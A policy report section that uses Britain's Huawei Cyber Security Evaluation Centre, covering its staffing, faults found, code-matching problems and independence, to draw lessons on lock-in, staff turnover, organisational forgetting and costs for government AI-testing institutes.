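The figures below come mainly from the HCSEC Oversight Board's annual reports, beginning with the *1st Annual Report 2015*. A product evaluation examines one product, usually in isolation, while a solution evaluation examines products as an operator has combined them in its network.

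| Year of work | Staff | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 5 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | – | – | – | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | – | 27 | 3 | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | Only limited assurance |
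| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in product quality |

Between 2015 and 2018, the staff grew by about a quarter and the number of product evaluations almost quadrupled. The board attributed gains in productivity to better scanning tools and, later, a larger building. The count is only a rough measure of output, since some products take much longer to examine than others. The count fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, as staff could do the most sensitive work only inside the building.

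The centre was slow to recruit staff. From April to December 2015, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, it received 359 applications, interviewed 115 people by telephone and 29 in person, and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew just before starting, which left eight recruits, or one for every 45 applications. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Getting it typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. In 2017 three people already hired failed the vetting and had to leave.

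The reports also show how many people left, a figure that is hard to find for AISI or for African drug regulators. Six people resigned in 2019, which at one point reduced the staff to 34, and two resigned in 2020. On average, about a tenth of the staff resigned each year, so the centre would need about four recruits a year to stay at 39. At the 2015 success rate, that would take about 180 applications a year. The pandemic may have discouraged people from changing jobs in 2020, so the usual departure rate could be higher.

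### The faults the team found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors that outsiders could exploit. The NCSC attributed the increase to the team's growing skill and to a few badly written components, and did not think it meant that Huawei's products had become worse.

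In 2019 the team found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* calls "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its repair added a command that switched off other protections. An evaluator without the skill to examine the repair would have recorded the problem as solved.

Since 2012 the centre had normally reported each fault to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a fault was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while operators protected their networks, as it did in 2019.

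### Matching inspected code to running code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. Another program turns it into a binary, the file of instructions that a machine runs. Huawei let the Banbury team read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If a binary came from source code other than what the team had read, the team's reading would reveal little about the network.

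The team could check this by building its own binary from the source code and comparing it with the version Huawei had released. The two files didn't have to be identical, since a build may record the date, for example, but the team had to be able to explain every difference. The board called a successful match "binary equivalence".

HCSEC first attempted this in 2011 and failed because Huawei had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei finished supplying the full code in 2017. By then the evaluators already knew that Huawei also could not reliably rebuild its own products. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the machines that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different results from the same input. The evaluators could not easily recreate many of these build set-ups.

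Huawei and HCSEC tried to fix the process for four products. By July 2018 they had succeeded with one, about seven years after the first attempt. No British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have. The team had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, but it did so through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC wanted matching to be a routine result of how Huawei made software. The NCSC doubted that the improvement would last.

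The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* was the first to offer only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks of using Huawei. The board could not confirm that the equipment in use ran the code that had been inspected. It had also learned that an operating system in many products would lose its maker's normal support in 2020, although the products would stay in use for longer. In 2019 the board added that Huawei had no credible plan for fixing its software engineering. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years but had not specified how.

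The board was slow to change its conclusion. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) already described both the missing code and the failed rebuilds, but still concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. A minister who read only the conclusion would not have learned of the most important finding for another year.

Huawei read the reports more favourably. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 report confirmed that the equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in (Huawei, 2019). In the report, the NCSC made the narrower claim that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects identified. This covered only the defects the team had found, and for most products the team could not yet show that the code it had read was the code running on them.

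Testers of AI models have a similar problem. With an open-weight model, they can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file they tested and check that a ministry's copy has the same one. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so outsiders can't do this. The developer may also change the filters or instructions around the model without changing the model. Testers could send the same questions every week and compare the answers, which would reveal large changes but might miss small ones. For stronger proof, an auditor would have to inspect the developer's deployment records. Even then, a match would prove only that the ministry was using the model the testers had examined, not that the model was good, and the same is true of a match for Huawei's code.

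### What the findings changed, and what they did not

HCSEC could get particular faults repaired, but it had much less influence on how Huawei wrote software. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the circuit boards that ran the ageing operating system. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left about a quarter still needing work. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei also fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but the overall quality of its software had not improved.

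The critical reports did not lead to a ban. In January 2020, after two years of reports that gave only limited assurance, the government set out how operators should use high-risk suppliers and made HCSEC's continued work a condition of using Huawei. But in July it decided that operators must remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

The immediate reason was a change in American export rules in May 2020, which restricted the technology Huawei could use. The NCSC feared that it and HCSEC could no longer give enough assurance about some Huawei products. The Oversight Board had no input into either decision.

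Even so, HCSEC's experience probably helped the government understand what it could no longer check. In late 2019 the team had begun to examine products in which Huawei had replaced American components. Its initial work suggested that these products would need much more hardware analysis, which might limit how many it could examine. A government without its own evaluators would have found it harder to tell whether the redesigned equipment was merely different or too difficult to assess.

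American sanctions also affected the evaluators, because HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. After the United States put that subsidiary on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, the centre had trouble getting some testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, which Huawei still owned indirectly. Huawei's ownership had exposed a British security team to a dispute between the United States and China, much as the American order of June 2026 affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

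### How independent was it?

The best evidence of HCSEC's independence is that the board published reports calling Huawei's defects "serious and systematic" and its repair plan unacceptable. All the board's members approved the reports, including Huawei's own executives. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether HCSEC could operate without interference from Huawei's headquarters, and found no major concerns. Huawei kept funding the centre, whose 2018 budget was 60 per cent higher than the year before, partly because of the move to a new building.

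But HCSEC depended on Huawei for almost everything it examined. Huawei's incomplete deliveries of code had undermined the inspections for years. In 2019 Huawei was late in meeting five of 30 requests for hardware, and in 2020 it was late in meeting six of nine. The board did not think these delays had harmed the work overall. In 2020 a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the team examined. The document that gave HCSEC's director authority over money and staff expired that December, and Huawei was late in renewing it.

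Ernst & Young's audits reached reassuring conclusions, but they covered budgets, hiring and reporting, not the quality of the tests. The NCSC judged the quality of the tests, and repeatedly called the team "world-class". It had good technical knowledge, but it also had an interest in the outcome because it had helped design the arrangement. It described the discovery of serious faults as a sign that the arrangement was working. That is reasonable, but finding few faults could also have been presented as a success. An outside team that re-examined a few products would have provided better evidence.

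On balance, HCSEC made independent judgements but relied on Huawei for access to the code. Huawei's funding does not seem to have softened the findings, probably because the government controlled vetting, led senior appointments and published the results. Huawei also had a strong reason to tolerate criticism, since it wanted to keep its British customers and reassure other governments. A vendor with less to lose might stop paying. Huawei's control over the code did more damage, because for several years it prevented the evaluators from confirming that they were inspecting the right code.

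### What AI companies now offer governments

AI companies' agreements with governments mostly concern the use of the companies' products. OpenAI for Countries, a programme announced in May 2025, offers governments help with building data centres, adapting ChatGPT to local needs and supporting start-ups. OpenAI also expects partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. Estonia agreed that year to bring an education version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic, signed in February 2026, covers health, education and government software, and includes training and credits for the government's developers.

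Some agreements also mention safety, including those South Korea signed in 2026. Britain signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both companies agreed to explore uses of AI in public services, and OpenAI also agreed to share technical information with AISI.

| Subject | Huawei's centre | Public terms of the AI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A full-time team with access to source code | Shared methods and some joint tests, with no guaranteed access to unreleased models |
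| Training | Evaluators learned on the job | Mostly for users and software developers |
| Money | Huawei paid salaries, equipment and premises | Credits in some agreements |
| Confidentiality | Board members could not disclose confidential information without the owner's consent | Detailed terms are rarely public |
| Publication | Annual reports under a government chair | Rarely specified; South Korea's institute intends to publish unless the company refuses |

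HCSEC had much stronger terms than these agreements appear to offer. The comparison is incomplete because governments and companies have published memoranda and announcements but few of the contracts behind them. A contract might give a ministry testing rights that the announcement doesn't mention, or forbid the ministry to publish test results.

A course on using Claude or ChatGPT can make officials more productive and may help testers learn to write clear instructions, but it does not teach anyone to design a test or notice a faulty score. An importing state that wants those skills should ask the AI company to let the state's testers work on evaluations alongside the company's own, and to share the records of failed runs with them as well as the final results.

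### How a test team becomes locked in

Leaving a supplier can take years. BT signed its contract with Huawei in 2005, and in 2020 the government thought operators needed seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. Engineers must often visit a site to replace telecoms equipment, but a ministry could switch to another AI model much faster if its software can work with several suppliers.

There is little direct evidence on lock-in among AI test teams. One vendor-funded team, HCSEC, remained critical, but it had unusually strong government oversight, so its record does not show how a small institute without such protection would behave. The likely routes to dependence are still fairly clear, and some are easy to close.

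Free credits are probably the easiest to replace. The NCSC estimates that ten attempts at a simulated attack cost £650, so an institute could run that test on 20 models a year for £13,000. Other tests would cost more, but a government that can pay several testers should also be able to pay for much of their model use. It can still accept credits for extra work, as long as its essential tests don't depend on them.

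Cloud contracts are harder to leave because they can tie a team's data, security approvals and software to one company. If an AI developer helps build a state's national data centre, the state's evaluators may also depend on that developer for computing. The contract could reserve some machines for the institute, let it run any company's models on them, and bar the developer from seeing the test questions. The institute should also keep its questions, code and results in formats that work on other systems.

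If an institute's automated grader is built on a vendor's model and the vendor retires that model, the institute has to use another grader, and its new scores may not be comparable with its old ones. Before switching, it could have both graders mark the same few hundred answers, have people check the disagreements, and publish the difference in scores. It should also save every original answer so that it can regrade old tests.

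Staff may become attached to the model they know best and underestimate a rival's because they prompt it badly. An institute can reduce this risk by having each tester work regularly with models from at least two developers, including an open-weight model.

HCSEC's experience suggests some further terms for any agreement in which a vendor pays for evaluation. The government should choose the head of the team and decide what it tests. The vendor should pay for several years in advance, so it can't cut the budget after a bad report. The agreement should set deadlines for access, with penalties for missing them, since Huawei's deliveries were still late after years of audits. It should also identify the exact version under test and require the vendor to give notice of changes.

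The vendor may reasonably ask the government to withhold trade secrets, or to delay publication while it repairs a dangerous flaw. It should not be able to block publication of the overall conclusion. A small state may be unable to get all these terms from a company as large as OpenAI, but it can still find out how much it depends on the vendor. Once a year, its team could repeat one important evaluation without the vendor's credits, cloud or grader, and record how long the work takes and which parts the team cannot do.

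## What the cases share and where they differ

Huawei's centre had capable evaluators who for years could not confirm that they were reading the right code. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to inspect almost everything about a model, but has not publicly evaluated one. The table below compares the ten cases on the five questions about who controls a test. Any team's own government or main funder can shut it down, so the column on who could stop the work lists only outsiders.

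| Case | Who chose the test? | Who ran it? | Who could interpret it? | Who paid? | Which outsiders could stop it? | Years to first independent result | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Its staff | Its staff | Its staff | British government | Developers, Washington | Under 1 | Voluntary access to closed models |
| Test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model | British and American institutes | The same institutes | The same institutes | Their governments | Nobody, once testers have the weights | One week, by existing teams | Closed models for comparison |
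| EU AI Office | The Office, with contractors | Mostly contractors | Safety unit of about 40, so far unproven | EU budget | Developers, at the risk of a fine; Washington | None public after 2 | Contractors |
| Singapore and Australia | Members of the joint network | Members of the joint network | Singapore, with partners; Australia unproven | Mainly member governments | Developers of closed models | Under 1, from Singapore's first joint test to its own design | Partners' languages and test sets |
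| India and Kenya | Indian researchers; network leaders | Universities; network partners | Scattered specialists | Indian government; foreign funders in Kenya | Developers, foreign funders | None public from a government team | Experienced staff |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Its staff | Six testers | Its staff, so far unproven | Korean government | Developers | 1 | Access before release |
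| Sapphire measurement in Glasgow | Glasgow physicists | The same physicists, with a Russian visitor | Both | – | Nobody, though Moscow could slow it | 1 after the first visit | One visiting expert |
| Emirates' nuclear regulator | The regulator | Its staff and contractors | Its staff, many of them foreign | Government and licence fees | South Korea, by withholding its reviews | Nearly 3 | Korean reviews, foreign staff |
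| Tanzania's drug regulator | The regulator | Companies test; the regulator reviews | Its reviewers and outside experts | Mostly company fees | Companies, by not applying | Unclear; other countries took 3 to 10 to reach the same level | Fees, too few specialists |
| Huawei's centre in Britain | The centre and the security agency | The centre | The centre and the security agency | Huawei | Huawei | Nearly 8 to match code | Huawei's code |

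The column of years uses a different milestone for each case, because no single one fits them all. It shows the time AISI took to first test unreleased models, the Emirates to issue the first reactor licence, and the Huawei centre to first match the code it had inspected to a released product. The Huawei centre had been finding faults long before that. A gap of a year or two between rows therefore means little. The much larger gap between AISI and the Huawei centre mostly reflects how long Huawei took to supply complete code and a process that could rebuild its products.

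### Hiring, practice and the power to refuse

The teams that produced good work early usually began with people who had done similar work. AISI's leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the Emirates hired senior staff from established nuclear regulators. The Glasgow physicists borrowed an expert from Moscow. Even Hyundai, which largely taught itself to design engines, had help from freelance Japanese engineers. In each case, the newcomers learned from someone who could tell them when a result looked wrong.

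Money may partly explain this pattern, since Britain and the Emirates could both afford experienced people. South Korea's safety institute, which started with borrowed staff, might be an exception, but it has published too little to show how well it tests. Singapore is a better candidate for an exception, because its team learned a good deal from partners during the joint exercises.

Practice on real decisions also helped. The Emirates' regulator licensed the search for a site before it had to assess a reactor, and the Huawei team found more faults as its skill grew. India has funded plenty of research but has not yet assigned a government team to assess a new model by a deadline.

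But repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough. Hyundai built Mitsubishi's engines for about a decade without learning to design one, and we can infer little from South Korea's 42 evaluations about the skill behind them. Learning was clearest where something exposed mistakes. Singapore's partners got a different score, Hyundai's engines broke, and a visitor to the Glasgow physicists refused to believe a result after one good morning. A new institute should probably arrange for that kind of correction before it tries to run more tests.

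The cases differ most in the power to refuse entry. The Emirates' regulator kept a finished reactor waiting for its licence, and a drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw an AI model but had not publicly done so by late November 2026. AISI and South Korea's institute have no such power.

A regulator that can refuse entry gets better evidence, but it still needs the skill to judge that evidence. The EU had legal powers before it had many testers, while AISI developed skilled testers without any legal powers. The power to refuse entry also gives a regulator less leverage in a small market that a supplier can do without.

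Huawei's centre is the hardest case to reconcile with a simple account of independence, because it severely criticised the company that paid for it. Strong government oversight probably made this criticism possible.

### How organisations forget

An institute can lose the skill it has gained when trained people leave, as some did at AISI, the EU AI Office and Huawei's centre. Economists have studied how much knowledge organisations lose when people leave or work slows down, but mostly in factories.

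The best-known example comes from the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards quickly lost the knowledge they gained from production. kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which quotes a book by Hidalgo, gives their estimate of the loss as 15 to 25 per cent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have 3 to 14 per cent of its knowledge left after a year.

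Later research made this example much less dramatic. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. He found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". kingcnut gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave 48 to 69 per cent of what the yards had learned after a year, but Thompson's own summary is the better guide.

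In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores' costs per pizza fell as they gained experience, but what they learned faded rapidly. Knowledge spread between stores with the same owner.

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the 250 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, Lockheed needed about a sixth of the labour that the first had taken. Then the hours per plane rose again. Benkard checked whether a strike in 1977 could explain the rise and found that it could not. His model of experience is simple:

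experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

Here δ (delta) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated it at 0.96, so about 61 per cent would survive a year (0.96 to the power of 12). Experience faded more slowly than in the original ship study or the pizza study. Part of the loss came from Lockheed's union contract, which gave senior workers first claim on better jobs. One vacancy could set off a chain of as many as ten moves, so people who had never left the company had to learn new jobs.

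Benkard also found that only about 70 per cent of the experience of building one version of the plane carried over to another. AI testers may have a similar problem when a new model appears. But *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) describes a high-technology component factory where productivity improved when it made several generations of a product at once, because workers could apply what they knew about the older ones. The study found no evidence of forgetting in ten years of data. It also lists six earlier studies that found significant forgetting and two that found little or none, so how fast organisations forget seems to depend a lot on the work.

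### Turnover and fading skill

The ship and pizza studies did not establish that turnover caused the forgetting. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, tried to isolate its effect by recording every shift on a line where workers cut salted codfish with a mechanical saw. About three permanent workers ran the line until a seasonal rush, when the company raised the number of workers to between six and ten, partly with temporary staff. The beginners worked slowly, partly because they feared the blade, and productivity fell. An institute that doubles its staff by hiring beginners also lowers its average experience, even if nobody leaves.

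The best evidence on staff departures comes from ambulance crews. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records of emergency calls for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Because the records track individual paramedics, the paper can separate the fading of a person's own skill from the loss when an experienced person left and a new one arrived. Turnover contributed twice as much to organizational forgetting as fading skill did.

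A simplified version of their model divides the loss in this way:

1 − γ = (1 − λ) + (λ − γ)

- λ (lambda) is the share of past experience that remains useful when a worker stays.
- γ (gamma, unrelated to the γ for absorptive capacity) is the share that the organisation keeps when the worker leaves.

If λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.7, a tenth of the experience would have faded anyway and the departure removes another two-tenths, the same two-to-one ratio. An institute can reduce the loss from departures by persuading people to stay, or by raising γ so that less of their knowledge leaves with them. For example, it could have two people work on each evaluation and keep notes on failed set-ups as well as final scores.

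Testing AI models differs from ambulance work in ways that make staff departures less damaging in some respects and more damaging in others. David and Brachet point out that when technology changes quickly, old experience loses value, so an organisation loses less when an experienced worker leaves. A departing tester's knowledge of one model's quirks might have been useless within months anyway. The ability to notice a broken test should last much longer and is harder to replace.

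Most of this research also measures the labour or money a task takes. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, a study of 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car maker, found that forgetting affected quality too. Even so, a government can't use any of these monthly rates to work out how fast a team of AI testers would lose its judgement.

### How many of forty testers can work alone

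A simple calculation shows how much turnover could matter. Suppose an institute has N posts, a share r of its staff stays each year, and a recruit needs T years to learn to work unsupervised. If the institute fills every vacancy at once, a post has a competent holder only when nobody has left it in the last T years. The chance of that is r to the power of T, so:

competent people = N × r^T

A different formula applies to fixed terms. If everyone serves exactly L years, nobody renews, and starting dates are evenly spread, the share who have completed a training period of T years is 1 − T/L.

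| Staffing of 40 posts | Years to learn the work | Competent people |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent stay each year | 1 | 36 |
| 75 per cent stay each year | 1 | 30 |
| 50 per cent stay each year | 1 | 20 |
| 50 per cent stay each year | 2 | 10 |
| Staggered two-year terms | 1 | 20 |
| Staggered two-year terms | 2 | 0 |
| Staggered five-year terms | 1 | 32 |

The first row roughly matches the resignation rate at Huawei's centre. The last row uses the length of time that scholarship students in the Emirates had to work for the regulator or the plant's owner. On paper, each of the seven institutes has 40 testers.

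The gap in useful work is probably wider than the gap in these numbers, because competent testers also have to supervise learners. In a team of 30 competent testers and ten learners, three testers can share the training of each learner, whereas in a team of ten competent testers and 30 learners, each tester has three people to train and little time left for testing.

T is the least certain input. The Glasgow physicists were already experts and still needed about a year to master one measurement. A tester who only runs established software might need a few months, while someone who designs simulated attacks might need several years.

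The formula also assumes that recruits arrive without the relevant skill, that nobody's skill fades, and that new staff are as likely to leave as experienced staff. The institute keeps more of its trained people than the formula predicts if most of the people who leave are recruits who quickly find the job doesn't suit them, and fewer if AI companies hire testers away just as they become good.

Hiring delays reduce the number of competent people further. If each post stays empty for six months after someone leaves, the number falls from 30 to about 26 in the second row and from 20 to about 15 in the third.

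If half of all recruits are experienced enough to work unsupervised from their first day, the number of competent people in the fourth row rises from ten to 25. This may be why two-year terms have suited AISI, which can recruit people who already know the work. A country that copied those terms but had to train almost everyone from scratch could find itself continually training new staff and completing very few evaluations.

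### What a team of forty would cost

Published British figures allow a rough estimate. The salary below is the most that AISI pays technical staff below its senior leaders, so it should be high. AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to pensions, and applying that rate to the whole salary slightly overstates the cost. The testing budget covers 50 tests on each of 20 models a year, with ten attempts at each test. It assumes £65 per attempt, the National Cyber Security Centre's figure for one full simulated attack.

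| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 40 testers at £145,000 | £5.8 million |
| Pensions | 28.97 per cent of salary | £1.7 million |
| Test runs | 10,000 attempts at £65 | £0.7 million |
| Everything else | Equal to salaries and pensions | £7.5 million |
| Total | | About £15.6 million |

The total is about $21 million. "Everything else" includes payroll taxes, managers, offices, computers, security staff and outside specialists, and its size is a guess. Without it, the team would cost about $11 million. If the institute spent as much per technical employee as AISI does, the total would be about $35 million, though AISI's budget also pays for a lot of research.

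Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation and the necessary talent would cost a state "tens of $ millions per year". The two estimates agree reasonably well, but theirs gives only an order of magnitude, doesn't specify the size of the team, and also covers training people to operate and adapt AI systems. They put the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI processors, the usual scale for frontier work, at $3 billion to $5 billion. The team of 40 would cost less than 1 per cent of that each year.

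On the same assumptions, a smaller team of ten testers running just as many tests would cost about £4.4 million, or $6 million. South Korea's whole institute has a budget of roughly £5 million. Salaries would be lower in many countries, but a government recruiting abroad would have to compete with British and American pay.

Turnover raises the government's cost per competent tester. At £15.6 million a year, that cost is about £520,000 if 30 of the 40 testers are competent, and £1.56 million if only ten are. These figures leave out recruitment costs, which would also rise with turnover.

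Higher pay could therefore be good value. Raising all 40 salaries by a fifth would add about £1.5 million a year, including pensions. An institute that keeps half its staff each year and takes a year to train recruits has 20 competent testers. The raise would pay for itself if that number rose to 22, which would require about 55 per cent of staff to stay each year. AI companies offer some of these people millions, so the raise might not keep the most sought-after testers. Others might care more about being able to renew a two-year contract, which would cost the institute very little to offer.
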